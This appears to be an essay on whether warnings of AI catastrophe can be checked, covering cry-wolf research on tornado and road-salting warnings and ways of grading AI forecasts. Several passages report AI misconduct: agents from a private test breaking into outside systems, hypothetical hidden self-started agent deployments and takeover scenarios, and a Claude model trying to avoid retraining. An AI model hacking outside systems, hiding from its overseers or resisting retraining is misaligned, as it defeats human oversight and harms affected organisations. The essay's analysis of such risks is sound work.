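The Rogue Replication Timeline, a variant of *AI 2027* by another writer, has the first wave of rogue AIs appear in mid-2026, which is almost exactly the right date. But it has them spread by copying themselves after somebody releases a capable model to the public, with about 100,000 running by November. The July agents came out of a private test, and nobody has reported that they copied themselves, so the matching date looks like luck.

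These scenarios still count against the general charge that warnings of AI catastrophe are unfalsifiable. Seven months before Barnett and colleagues published their essay, *AI 2027* made the kind of intermediate predictions that Barnett wanted from MIRI, dated so that readers could tell if they were wrong.

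## Do vague or failed warnings cost credibility?

Forecasters who put dates on their predictions, as Kokotajlo and his co-writers did in *AI 2027*, risk losing their audience when a date passes without the predicted event. Researchers call the tendency to ignore warnings after repeated false alarms the *cry-wolf effect*. Tornado warnings are a good place to look for it, because about three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms.

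### Electric shocks and icy roads

In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) described a long series of experiments in which volunteers waited for an electric shock. In one design, the warning came in three stages, and volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did anything acted as soon as the first stage began. Breznitz found that false alarms weakened both volunteers' fear and their efforts to protect themselves, and he considered the effects fairly strong. But he had deliberately made the threat intense so that personality differences would matter less. His volunteers also had little to go on except the warning, whereas someone at home during a tornado warning can look outside.

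In LeClerc and Joslyn's (2015) *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, students played the manager of a company that keeps roads free of ice. On each of 60 nights, they saw a temperature forecast and chose whether to salt the roads, which cost $1,000. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $5,000 penalty, so salting saved money on average whenever the chance of freezing was above 20 percent.

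Most of the students also got advice from a computer. LeClerc and Joslyn varied the chance of frost at which it recommended salt, and a lower threshold meant more false alarms. Some students saw the chance of frost as a number next to the advice. In the results below, trust is on a scale from 1 to 6, and cost is the average cost per night that the students' choices would lead to.

| Computer recommends salt from | False alarms | Trust: advice only | Trust: advice and probability | Cost: advice only | Cost: advice and probability |
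|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 68 percent | 2.29 | 2.38 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20 percent | 64 percent | 2.42 | 2.83 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30 percent | 60 percent | 2.69 | 2.77 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40 percent | 53 percent | 2.57 | 2.94 | $1,042 | $997 |

Students who had only the temperature forecast averaged $1,084, the same as those who got the most alarmist advice without a probability, so that advice didn't help. Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 percent saved about $16 a night, which could be chance. Keeping it at 20 percent and adding the probability saved about $59 a night, and the students followed the advice more often.

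PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that LeClerc and Joslyn found a moderate cry-wolf effect in weather decisions, and that they knew of no earlier controlled experiment that had found a significant one. A number would help because a mild night after a warning of "30 percent" doesn't look like a mistake. But false-alarm rates in the experiment only ranged from 53 to 68 percent, so it can't show what happens when nearly every warning fails.

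### Do people ignore tornado warnings?

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A false-alarm ratio one standard deviation higher, roughly the typical gap between an area and the average, went with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. These effects are large, but the study counted casualties and had no record of who had taken shelter.

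For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 residents of 17 places within a month of a tornado or a tornado warning and asked what they had done. For every extra percentage point in a county's false-alarm ratio, the odds that a resident had done anything in response were about 2 percent lower. At that rate, if 70 percent of people respond in one county, about 66 percent would respond in a county whose ratio is ten points higher.

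Oddly, the residents seemed not to have noticed how common false alarms were. Almost two-thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most of these places more than half the warnings had been false. A resident's own rating also didn't predict whether that person took action. If false alarms make people complacent, they apparently do so even when people don't notice how common they are. Counties with many false alarms may also differ in ways that Trainor and colleagues didn't measure. Only about one in nine of the households they tried to survey took part, and the researchers advise significant caution about the result.

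*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in a larger sample of 4,162 people, drawn from four online surveys in the southeastern states. Neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people protected themselves. People who *believed* false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because those who follow warnings closely notice more of them, both false and accurate. Earlier studies of hurricanes and floods mostly found no cry-wolf effect either.

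Together, these studies suggest that false alarms do some harm to later warnings, though the harm is usually modest and sometimes too small to detect. Stating a probability seems to help. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* tested five ways of adding a probability to the standard tornado map, and people understood those versions better.

The research covers failed warnings much better than vague ones. A tornado warning names an area and an expiry time, so everyone can tell afterwards whether it was right. None of these researchers varied how vague the warning was, except by including or leaving out the probability.

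### The charge against people who warn about AI

At a conference in December 2024, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose told a panel that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem. Companies kept releasing new systems without the world ending, and people were starting to discount the predictions. At the same event, the investor Sarah Guo argued more broadly that people had once expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world.

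Guo's historical comparisons are weak because they involve fears for passengers and pedestrians, not for humanity. Victorian doctors did speculate that the jolting of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers were frightened of overhead wires after one killed a telegraph lineman in public in 1889. A closer comparison is the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared in 2008 would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists quickly explained why it wouldn't, whereas many leading AI experts are worried about AI themselves.

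Roose's charge is harder to dismiss. Defenders of the warners ask which prediction failed. The best-known warnings of 2023 were an open letter calling for a six-month pause, a one-sentence statement on extinction, and an article by Yudkowsky in Time magazine, and none of them gave a date for the catastrophe. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave a range that year, expecting AI smarter than humans in 5 to 20 years, but nobody can mark that wrong until 2043. One defender asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had already failed, and judged that no reply contained one. This is weak evidence that no such prediction exists, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them were sympathetic to the warners.

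Critics mostly point to proposals for regulation. In 2023 a think tank, The Future Society, proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10²³ calculations, a level that a freely downloadable Meta model had already passed. Proposing a precaution isn't predicting a disaster, but people can infer from a threshold roughly where its proponents think the danger starts. If dozens of models pass it harmlessly, people have some reason to trust the next threshold less.

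Nobody can find the failed predictions partly because so few of the warnings were specific enough to fail. Roose was describing people who don't check the wording. They have heard for years that AI might kill everyone and have formed some idea of when, and every harmless release makes that idea less plausible. When a warning gives no deadline, people have to guess one, and they may well guess next year.

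The defender who made the Twitter appeal conceded that the charge would become fair if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appeared within about ten years. Judging a warning can take that long or longer. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes how Allan Mazur of Syracuse University studied 31 public controversies over technology and health from 1948 to 1971. He chose cases a generation old because by then people knew enough to judge many of them.

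### Was GPT-2 a false alarm?

Critics often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and supposedly called too dangerous to release. It was tiny by current standards, and its text often became incoherent after a few paragraphs.

OpenAI's original warning about GPT-2 was milder than the story people now tell. The company held back the full model because it feared malicious uses such as misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. It did not predict that GPT-2 would escape human control or kill anyone. It called the decision an experiment and said it was unsure the decision was right. It released a small version at once, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November 2019, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

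OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 is therefore a poor example of a failed prediction of catastrophe. It was a vague warning about misuse, since OpenAI did not specify an amount of harm, a date or a probability. The later releases partly tested it, and little visible harm followed once anyone could download the full model, which suggests that OpenAI had been overcautious about GPT-2. But the concern itself was sound, since people have used later language models for every item on OpenAI's list. A grader could reasonably conclude that OpenAI was right about the kind of harm but raised the concern too early, with GPT-2.

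The story still damaged the credibility of later warnings, because "too dangerous to release" is easier to remember than a paragraph about phishing. OpenAI had clearly stated its uncertainty, but most people who repeat the story leave that out.

### How people took the warnings of 2026

By July 2026, people who warned of AI catastrophe could point to a real incident. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, wrote that earlier predictions of such incidents had often been dismissed as hypothetical or alarmist. Some experts had expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the 1979 American nuclear accident. Connor Leahy, who campaigns for controls on AI, told them that people in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University doubted that the break-in would bring regulation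 by itself, but thought it added to that spring's alarm over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Officials evidently still reacted to an actual attack after years of discounted warnings. Credibility matters more for dangers that nobody can see yet, such as extinction, because people who can see a danger don't need to trust the person warning them.

Other people thought the attack was a marketing stunt. A Bluesky user told Casey Newton, Platformer's columnist, that a company dependent on investment was just boasting about its super-powerful model. Newton called this ridiculous, because OpenAI had lost control of its models. The order of events supports Newton, since Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

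A more careful version of the suspicion is that the failure was real and OpenAI used it to promote its models. Newton granted that the company might benefit from presenting a security lapse as proof of its models' power, but doubted that the benefit was worth the damage. The security researcher Jake Williams thought OpenAI's claim that its test system had been "highly isolated" was either an excuse or marketing. Kahn and Forlini also recalled that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of fearmongering to get rules that would hold back smaller rivals.

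People who suspect a speaker's motives may discount a warning even if the speaker has never been wrong. This problem is different from crying wolf, and a better record would only partly fix it.

The warnings of September 2026 got the same divided reception. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, Futrelle (2026) compared the summer's disclosures to spotting a cockroach, which usually means there are more. By then OpenAI had also confirmed that its agents had got into a German wiki and RubyGems, a widely used library of code. Two days later, in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped* on the conservative site Hot Air, Strom (2026) described the warnings as mainly a ploy by AI companies to form a cartel. Strom still listed cyberattacks among AI's real dangers. The cartel theory is a poor fit for Coxon, who had quit Anthropic and accused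 both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

Futrelle also quotes Cotra, the investigator, who felt that the July incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra was describing how closely the incident resembled a takeover, and the chance of a real one could still be 5 percent or 80 percent. Readers could easily mistake the figure for a probability, and a number makes a warning more precise only if they know what it measures.

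These reactions come from columnists, campaigners and social-media users, not a sample of the public, so they can't show whether trust in AI warnings rose or fell overall. They show even less about the effect of vagueness. To measure that effect, researchers could give people the same warning with and without a date and a probability, tell them what happened next, and ask how much they would trust the speaker's next warning.

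### The cost of staying quiet

Forecasters who cut down on false alarms usually have more *misses*, disasters that arrive without a warning. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, American forecasters had raised their threshold for tornado warnings without becoming more skilful. They issued fewer false alarms, missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons told the Monitor that the change still had merit because of the deaths he and Sutter had linked to false alarms.

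*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that misses, like false alarms, lowered people's trust in the weather service and made them less inclined to respond to a future warning.

Whether missed events or false alarms do more harm depends on the numbers. Suppose cautious forecasters warn of nine tornadoes out of ten, but issue so many false alarms that only 70 percent of people take shelter when warned. Stricter forecasters warn of seven out of ten, and 80 percent take shelter. If nobody shelters without a warning, the cautious forecasters protect 63 percent of the people in danger (0.9 × 0.7) and the strict ones 56 percent (0.7 × 0.8), so the cautious forecasters do more good despite losing some credibility. They would protect fewer people than the strict forecasters if fewer than about 62 percent of people heeded their warnings.

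The larger the possible loss, the more false alarms are worth accepting. In the road-salting game, the best threshold was 20 percent, and 64 percent of the recommendations at that threshold were false alarms. If a precaution reliably prevents a disaster and costs a hundredth as much as the disaster would, it is worth taking at any probability above 1 percent. Someone who warned at that level could be wrong 99 times out of 100 and still be giving good advice. But it is hard to get people to listen after 99 false alarms, which is another reason to state the 1 percent probability in every warning.

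### When a warning works

A warning that people act on can look like a false alarm afterwards, because the disaster doesn't happen. Because of this *prevention problem*, both sides like to cite the year-2000 computer bug, and Strom has compared fear of AI to it.

Programmers had saved space by storing years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. People feared that banks, hospitals and power grids would fail, and some expected planes to crash. Programmers spent more than a decade on repairs, governments spent billions, and January 1, 2000 passed with little trouble. The quiet day was about as likely if the repairs had worked as if there had been little to repair, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it doesn't settle whether the danger had been real.

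Better evidence came from computers that nobody had repaired properly. Engineers could set a machine's clock forward and watch it fail, which proved before the deadline that the fault existed. Repairs also missed some faults. A computer at a hospital in Sheffield, England, got the ages of pregnant women wrong, and more than 150 of them received incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy prepared much less and had little more trouble. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because Italian banks that used American software also benefited from the American repairs, but it does count against the most extreme predictions. The repairs probably prevented a great deal of ordinary disruption, but the evidence that they kept planes in the air is much weaker.

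The same question will come up about the safeguards that OpenAI announced in August 2026. If its agents attack nobody next year, the safeguards may have stopped them, or the agents may never have tried. OpenAI could find out by logging every attempt the safeguards block, and by repeating some of its tests in a sealed imitation of the internet with the new safeguards switched off. Such records could lend some support to Amodei's warning that a swarm might take over the internet "unless" companies take more care. They would not show that an extinction had been averted, because nobody can test that with the safeguards off.

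### Does vagueness protect a reputation?

Vagueness probably protects credibility in the short run, because nobody can point to the day on which a vague warning failed. Dated predictions risk public embarrassment. The defender who made the Twitter appeal recommended a version of this strategy, arguing that AI safety advocates would be less open to accusations of crying wolf if they made fewer and less specific forecasts.

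But this protection doesn't last, as Roose's remark shows. People lose patience with a warning that has no deadline, and its author can't show them that they are being unfair. The author also gets little credit when something does happen. Someone who had predicted in 2025 that an AI agent would break into an outside company by the end of 2026 would have been hard to dismiss as a salesman in July. A sceptic would not have accepted a general statement that AI was dangerous as a correct prediction.

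Readers also tend to lump vague warnings together, so careless people damage the credibility of careful ones. After a study in which a Claude model sometimes tried to avoid retraining, one of the researchers complained that an activist account had made it sound as though the model had been caught trying to escape in the real world. Someone replied that the account had quoted the researcher almost word for word. But the account had left out that the researchers set up the situation themselves. A reader who later learns this may well trust both the account and the researchers less.

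Openness about mistakes can repair some of the damage. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies that transparency can reduce scepticism and increase trust in the message and its source. Trainor and colleagues found that the public already makes allowances. When they asked people to define a false alarm, 41 percent described a reasonable warning that did not come true, while 35 percent described one with no good basis. Forecasters who explain what they saw and why it worried them give people a reason to put a failure in the first group, but this is hard to do if the warning never set out its grounds.

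Some campaigners reject this caution because they think hedged language doesn't produce urgent political action. They argue that overconfidence damages their credibility only with technical experts, whose opinion matters less than that of voters and ministers. They may be right about what moves politicians, but the students in the road-salting experiment followed advice *more* often when it came with an honest probability, even though that probability was usually below 50 percent.

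That finding may not apply to AI. The chance of frost came from real forecasts, and the students could compare it with what happened on 60 nights. Hubinger's ">10%" has no such record, and a sceptic may find a made-up number more irritating than a vague word. Warners would deserve more belief if they had already published probabilities for smaller events, such as break-ins, that people could check within a year or two.

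## How can predictors be brought to state checkable claims in advance?

A few forecasters already publish dated claims about AI and later grade them. Their experience is a fair guide to what we can learn from precise claims and what a list of them tends to leave out.

### Forecasts that somebody went back and graded

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo compared their scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. For each numerical prediction, they calculated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall figure was about 0.65. They judged most of the scenario's descriptive claims to be on schedule.

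The results for each prediction are more useful than their average. The scenario predicted that the best score on a standard set of programming problems would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. It also predicted that OpenAI would earn revenue at a rate of $18 billion a year, and the actual rate reached about $20 billion. Someone who had predicted only that AI would "get much better at programming and make a lot of money" could have claimed both as successes, and nobody would have noticed that programming was behind schedule and revenue slightly ahead.

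Even with numerical predictions, Lifland and Kokotajlo had to choose how to grade. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within each category first to stop that subject from dominating. They explained this choice, and averaging all 15 equally would have given a more flattering 75 percent. A forecaster who announces the averaging rule along with the predictions doesn't have to choose one after seeing the results. They also had to decide whether to grade their model or the graph they had published, which differed because the graph contained an error. For the length of programming task that AI could reliably complete, progress was 1.04 times the pace implied by the model but only 0.66 times the pace on the graph.

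The verdict also changed as more data came in. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added that the pace looked more like 75 percent. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the world was five months ahead of the scenario on one measure, how much AI is speeding up AI research. That calculation depends on METR's rough estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

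The scenario had also predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents in ordinary use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Google's Gemini told a user to die. A footnote exempted incidents that users had prompted. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler", partly in response to users' prompts and partly unprompted. Lifland and Kokotajlo called this a potential counterexample but did not decide whether it counted. Their footnote had anticipated the problem of prompting, but it did not settle whether a partly prompted incident was exempt, and they had not named anyone to decide.

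An outside tracker, whose owner has no connection with the scenario's authors, divides *AI 2027* into 53 predictions and gives each a status:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The owner adds up the top three rows and reports that 51 percent are confirmed, ahead or on track. A prediction stays at "emerging" until explicit evidence supports another status, so the table doesn't distinguish an event that has half happened from a faint early sign of one. If all 13 "emerging" predictions came true, the total would be 75 percent. A reader can open each prediction's page to see the evidence, but most people will see only the total. Grading the event, its size and its date separately, as with partial credit, would show which of the 13 have partly come true.

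The tracker showed that predictions about security and government were coming true earlier than predictions about raw ability, which a single figure for the pace of progress would miss. In the scenario, an AI could find serious software flaws on its own in early 2027. Anthropic's Mythos model did so about a year earlier.

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, got a similar scorecard on its second anniversary. The grader marked three of its main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge, and stated what would change each verdict. The prediction marked wrong was that freely downloadable models would fade as leading companies kept their methods secret. In mid-2026 the best of these models were only three to six months behind the leading companies' models. The grader promised to reopen the question if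 the gap exceeded about 18 months for two model generations in a row.

A reader objected that investors still seemed to think secrecy was worth a lot. The grader conceded that "these models will fade" and "secrecy gives no lasting advantage" were separate claims, and defended the verdict only on the first. Because the condition was public, the two could argue about a number of months rather than whether Aschenbrenner had been "basically right". The grader also admitted that such scorecards favour the most concrete predictions, which may not be the most important ones.

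### Cotra's ten tasks

In January, Ajeya Cotra forecast what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. For each of five kinds of work, Cotra gave AI an 80 percent chance of being able to do an easier task and a 20 percent chance of being able to do a harder one. Cotra scored these ten forecasts in August in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Kind of work | Easier task (80 percent) | Harder task (20 percent) |
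|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old: done | Slay the Spire 2, as well as a top player: not yet |
| Organising | A child's birthday party: unclear | A wedding with 100 guests: far off |
| Video | A coherent four-minute story: close | A film good enough for a festival: not yet |
| Designing games | A simple two-hour game: probably done | An excellent ten-hour game: not yet |
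| Maths | The hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | A paper fit for a top journal: unclear |

Two of the ten were hard to judge. One was organising a birthday party. Cotra thought AI ought to be able to do this but could find no case of it, and the two AI models that helped with the scoring disagreed. The other was writing a maths paper. AI agents had by then settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper themselves. Cotra had used the words "write a paper" in the January forecast but had mostly been thinking about the maths, and concluded that AI had met the forecast "in spirit".

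Whether the maths paper counts could change Cotra's score a good deal. Suppose that by December 31 AI has done every easier task except the party, and none of the harder ones except possibly the maths paper. Her average Brier score would be 0.10 if the paper doesn't count and 0.16 if it does.

Between January and August, the wording of one forecast also changed, so that the standard for Slay the Spire 2 went from a top player to a top player who had been playing for 50 hours. The verdict was the same under either wording, but the change shows why graders should work from an archived copy.

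The biggest gap in the list, which became visible only in July, was that none of the ten tasks concerned misbehaviour. In the same set of January forecasts, Planned Obsolescence gave a 0.5 percent chance to an "unrecoverable loss of control" in 2026, meaning AI systems that no human or organisation controlled and that even the US military could not stop. Cotra had made no forecast about less serious misconduct, so the Hugging Face break-in does not affect any of these scores.

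### Rewriting a warning

Cotra said in late August that the July incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Platformer also quoted this remark, which was much vaguer. Cotra was comparing the incident with the cheating of six months earlier, and no later event could prove the remark right or wrong.

After readers asked for clarification, Cotra explained on August 30 that in about six months, leading agents would likely be able to establish a hidden, lasting "rogue deployment" inside an AI company, meaning a group of agents running on the company's computers that no human started or knows about. Soon afterwards, Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that this might already be possible, and was "quite likely" to be possible within six months unless companies greatly improved their security.

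Here is how the clarified warning does on the six parts of a gradable prediction:

| Part | Present? |
|---|---|
| Event | Yes: a hidden, lasting group of agents inside an AI company |
| Size | Partly: the interview mentions 100, 1,000 or maybe 10,000 agents, but no length of time |
| Deadline | Yes: about the end of February 2027 |
| Probability | In words only: "likely" |
| Required cause | Yes: agents set it up without a human's instruction |
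| Judge | No |

This is a large improvement for a few sentences of explanation. But "capable of", like Amodei's "be able to", is about ability and not about what happens, and if the agents stayed hidden, nobody would know that the prediction had come true. It therefore takes two forecasts to replace the warning. One could test the ability directly:

> By February 28, 2027, an AI model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind will pass this test. Outside testers instruct the model to keep at least 100 unauthorised agents running for seven days on a sealed copy of its developer's systems, with the usual security in place. The model passes if the security staff, who know a test may come but not when, fail to find the agents. Three named experts, one chosen by a sceptic, judge the result. If no company allows the test, the forecast is void. I put the probability at __ percent.

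The other would cover the event itself:

> By February 28, 2027, AI agents will have started at least 100 other agents on computers that one of these companies controls, and kept them running for seven days without any human authorising or knowing about them. The company, a government body or outside investigators must confirm this publicly by August 31, 2027. The same three experts settle disputes. Probability: __ percent.

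Only Cotra can supply the two probabilities, which could be far apart. A person might give the ability 70 percent and the event 20 percent, then halve the second figure to 10 percent because such a deployment has only a 50 percent chance of becoming public by August. The July agents would not have met the second forecast, because humans had started them. Cotra might prefer other thresholds, but they need to be settled before the deadline. The "unless" clause about security is unnecessary, because a single probability can already include the chance that companies improve their security.

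Even if both forecasts came true, Steckler and Cotra could still disagree about takeover. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, takes escapes and hacking seriously but doubts that they lead to AI overthrowing governments by military force. Cotra's account relies on governments and armed forces coming to depend on AI, so a third forecast could name a date by which a particular army will let AI systems fire weapons without human approval.

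Some warnings already include much of what a checkable claim needs. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slowed down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The warning has a number, a deadline and a condition. But "powerful enough" is hard to check because nobody can safely test whether an AI could overthrow a government, so Christiano would need to name a lesser feat that would count as proof.

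A critic can also define a vague prediction strictly enough to check, which gives a company that dislikes the definition a good reason to publish its own. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* supplied a checkable definition and gave the prediction about a 6 percent chance of coming true under it. Its author thought Anthropic deserved some credit for predicting anything, but wished it had been more precise and had said what should happen along the way.

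### Finding the questions worth asking

It is easy to write a checkable claim that is uninformative about catastrophe. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (2024) looked for highly informative ones. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, asking each how likely AI was to reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, and which earlier events with at least a 10 percent chance of happening would change that estimate most. The team turned the answers into 75 questions with dates and thresholds. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it happened and if it didn't.

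A good question needs a possible answer that would change someone's mind and a reasonable chance of getting that answer. Suppose a person gives extinction a 10 percent chance. One event would raise this to 60 percent, but is only 1 percent likely. Another is 40 percent likely and would raise it to 16 percent, while its absence would lower it to 6. The average change in belief, in percentage points, is

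$$0.01 \times 50 + 0.99 \times 0.5 \approx 1.0$$

for the dramatic event and

$$0.4 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 4 = 4.8$$

for the ordinary one, which is therefore the better question. The institute's own measure, the *value of information*, rests on the same idea.

McCaslin and colleagues compared some of their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. One of the popular questions was about a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that people could not tell it from a human. The superforecasters said the answer would hardly affect their view of extinction risk.

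Several of the best questions described warning shots. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems will do any of several kinds of harm to a country's citizens, such as keeping at least 5 percent of voting-age people from taking part in a national election. Another is whether, by 2050, developers will have to try to disable or destroy an AI costing more than $5 million after it seeks power, for example by hacking or infiltrating key systems. The July incident may already have met that description, since OpenAI switched off the research model after the break-in, though the full criteria might exclude it. The institute recorded how far a group of forecasters expected such an event to change their minds. If the incident qualifies, the institute could now ask them whether their minds changed as much as they expected.

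The evidence for the method is still thin. Eight people supplied most of the ratings, and some at first gave answers that broke the rules of probability, such as rating two events together as more likely than one of them alone. The work also demanded a lot from experts, who were happy to suggest events but much less willing to put probabilities on 75 questions.

The two sides also disagree about which questions matter. For a small group of worried experts, the most informative of 13 questions was whether, by 2070, anyone would have built a general AI that behaves as intended. The more sceptical superforecasters ranked it seventh and gave more weight to visible harm. People who want their warnings to persuade sceptics should therefore make forecasts about the events that sceptics say would change their minds.

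### Does a good short-term record carry over?

If people who forecast next year well also forecast 2100 well, a few years of checkable claims would show whom to believe about extinction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is the best test of this so far. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises them.

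Superforecasters and experts in the relevant fields both underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and the experts had given 24.6 percent. AI reached gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance. But across all the questions, which also covered energy, weapons and other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

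Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. So neither sceptics who cite the superforecasters' general skill nor warners who cite the experts' better guesses about AI have proof of how high the risk is. This might change, since few of the 38 questions were about AI and many more fall due in 2030.

For dates too far off to wait for, the tournament also tried rewarding forecasters for accurately predicting what the other forecasters would say. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reports that people who were good at this tended to give lower risks. Among AI experts, the top fifth put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent for the experts as a whole. But that top fifth was only five people, and a forecaster can accurately predict what a crowd thinks even when the crowd is wrong.

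### Bets and markets

A bet gives both sides a reason to be precise, because neither will hand over money without agreeing on terms. After Cotra published the January forecasts, a reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against fast AI progress. The reader added that any deal would have to account for what both of them could earn by investing the money, and for Cotra's option to borrow instead.

This matters a great deal in a bet on human extinction, which is worth anything to the pessimist only if the sceptic pays first. Suppose the sceptic hands over $100 today, and the pessimist pays back $200 in ten years if humanity is still here. At 4 percent interest, $100 would grow to $148 anyway. The bet favours the pessimist only if the chance of catastrophe is above

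$$1 - \frac{148}{200} = 26\%$$

A pessimist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent should decline the bet, and declining doesn't show a lack of conviction. The same terms would suit the pessimist better at a higher interest rate. Bets on smaller events due within a year or two avoid most of these problems, since both people expect to be around to settle them.

Prediction markets let strangers make the same kind of bet, but most of the betting is on other subjects. In an analysis published by Asterisk (2026), a former technology chief of Metaculus found that sport makes up roughly 90 percent of trading on Kalshi. There were a few dozen markets on AI, with about $25 million in trades, and many of them were on which company would have the top model on a certain date. Kalshi settled its weekly version of that question by a popularity vote. The author doubted that anyone choosing a supplier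 or writing a regulation could learn much from these markets.

Markets with more trading were more accurate, but only among those that lasted at least 90 days. The study also counted 184 markets on whether leaders would keep their word, which is close to what a grader of AI warnings would want. Two-thirds of the money in those markets was on the release of the files about Jeffrey Epstein, and most of the rest was on President Trump. Markets can price a well-written question about AI agents, but traders are unlikely to ask for one, so somebody else has to write it and probably pay people to trade on it.

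### Public registers

Predictors can also record their forecasts in a register, which takes little effort. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, set up a questionnaire of about 30 questions. Half ask for a probability, and half ask for a range that the person is 90 percent sure will contain the answer. Carlini had noticed that confident people choose claims nobody can refute. They prefer "AIs can never reason" to "an AI will never beat a human at Go", which events have already disproved. Every January until 2030, Carlini emails participants to remind them what they said, so that optimists and pessimists alike are less likely to misremember their forecasts.

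Registers of other people's predictions need more care. The AI Prophecy Index (2025) lists 56 predictions by three people, with verdicts that an AI system helped to write. It marks as confirmed Aschenbrenner's prediction that big technology companies would reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026. The anniversary scorecard rated the same forecast as well behind, with $60 billion as the most generous estimate. The index's verdict rests on the total revenue of the three largest cloud businesses, including payments for ordinary storage. Both graders had access to the same accounts, but the prediction, as the index words it, doesn't define "AI revenue".

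Another statement the index counts as a confirmed prediction is that no major AI company has promised a fixed share of its resources to safety work at the critical time. That describes the present, so it could hardly fail. All three of the index's forecasters also expected AI to advance quickly. A register that leaves out people who expected little progress can't show whose view of AI has held up better.

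### Opponents who answer the same question

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI to search together for questions, to be resolved by 2030, that would change their minds. In its summary, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Even so, one reader of the report couldn't tell whether a criterion about AI copies that restart each other required the AI to break into other people's secure computers, which would be far harder.

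A simpler version took place in November 2026, when Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a critic who had called MIRI's warnings unfalsifiable. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil saw about a 20 percent chance that AI would become more competent than any human expert before 2029 through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. If it happens, Erdil's Brier score will be about 0.64 and Kokotajlo's will be below 0.25. If it doesn't, Erdil's will be about 0.04 and Kokotajlo's will be above 0.25.

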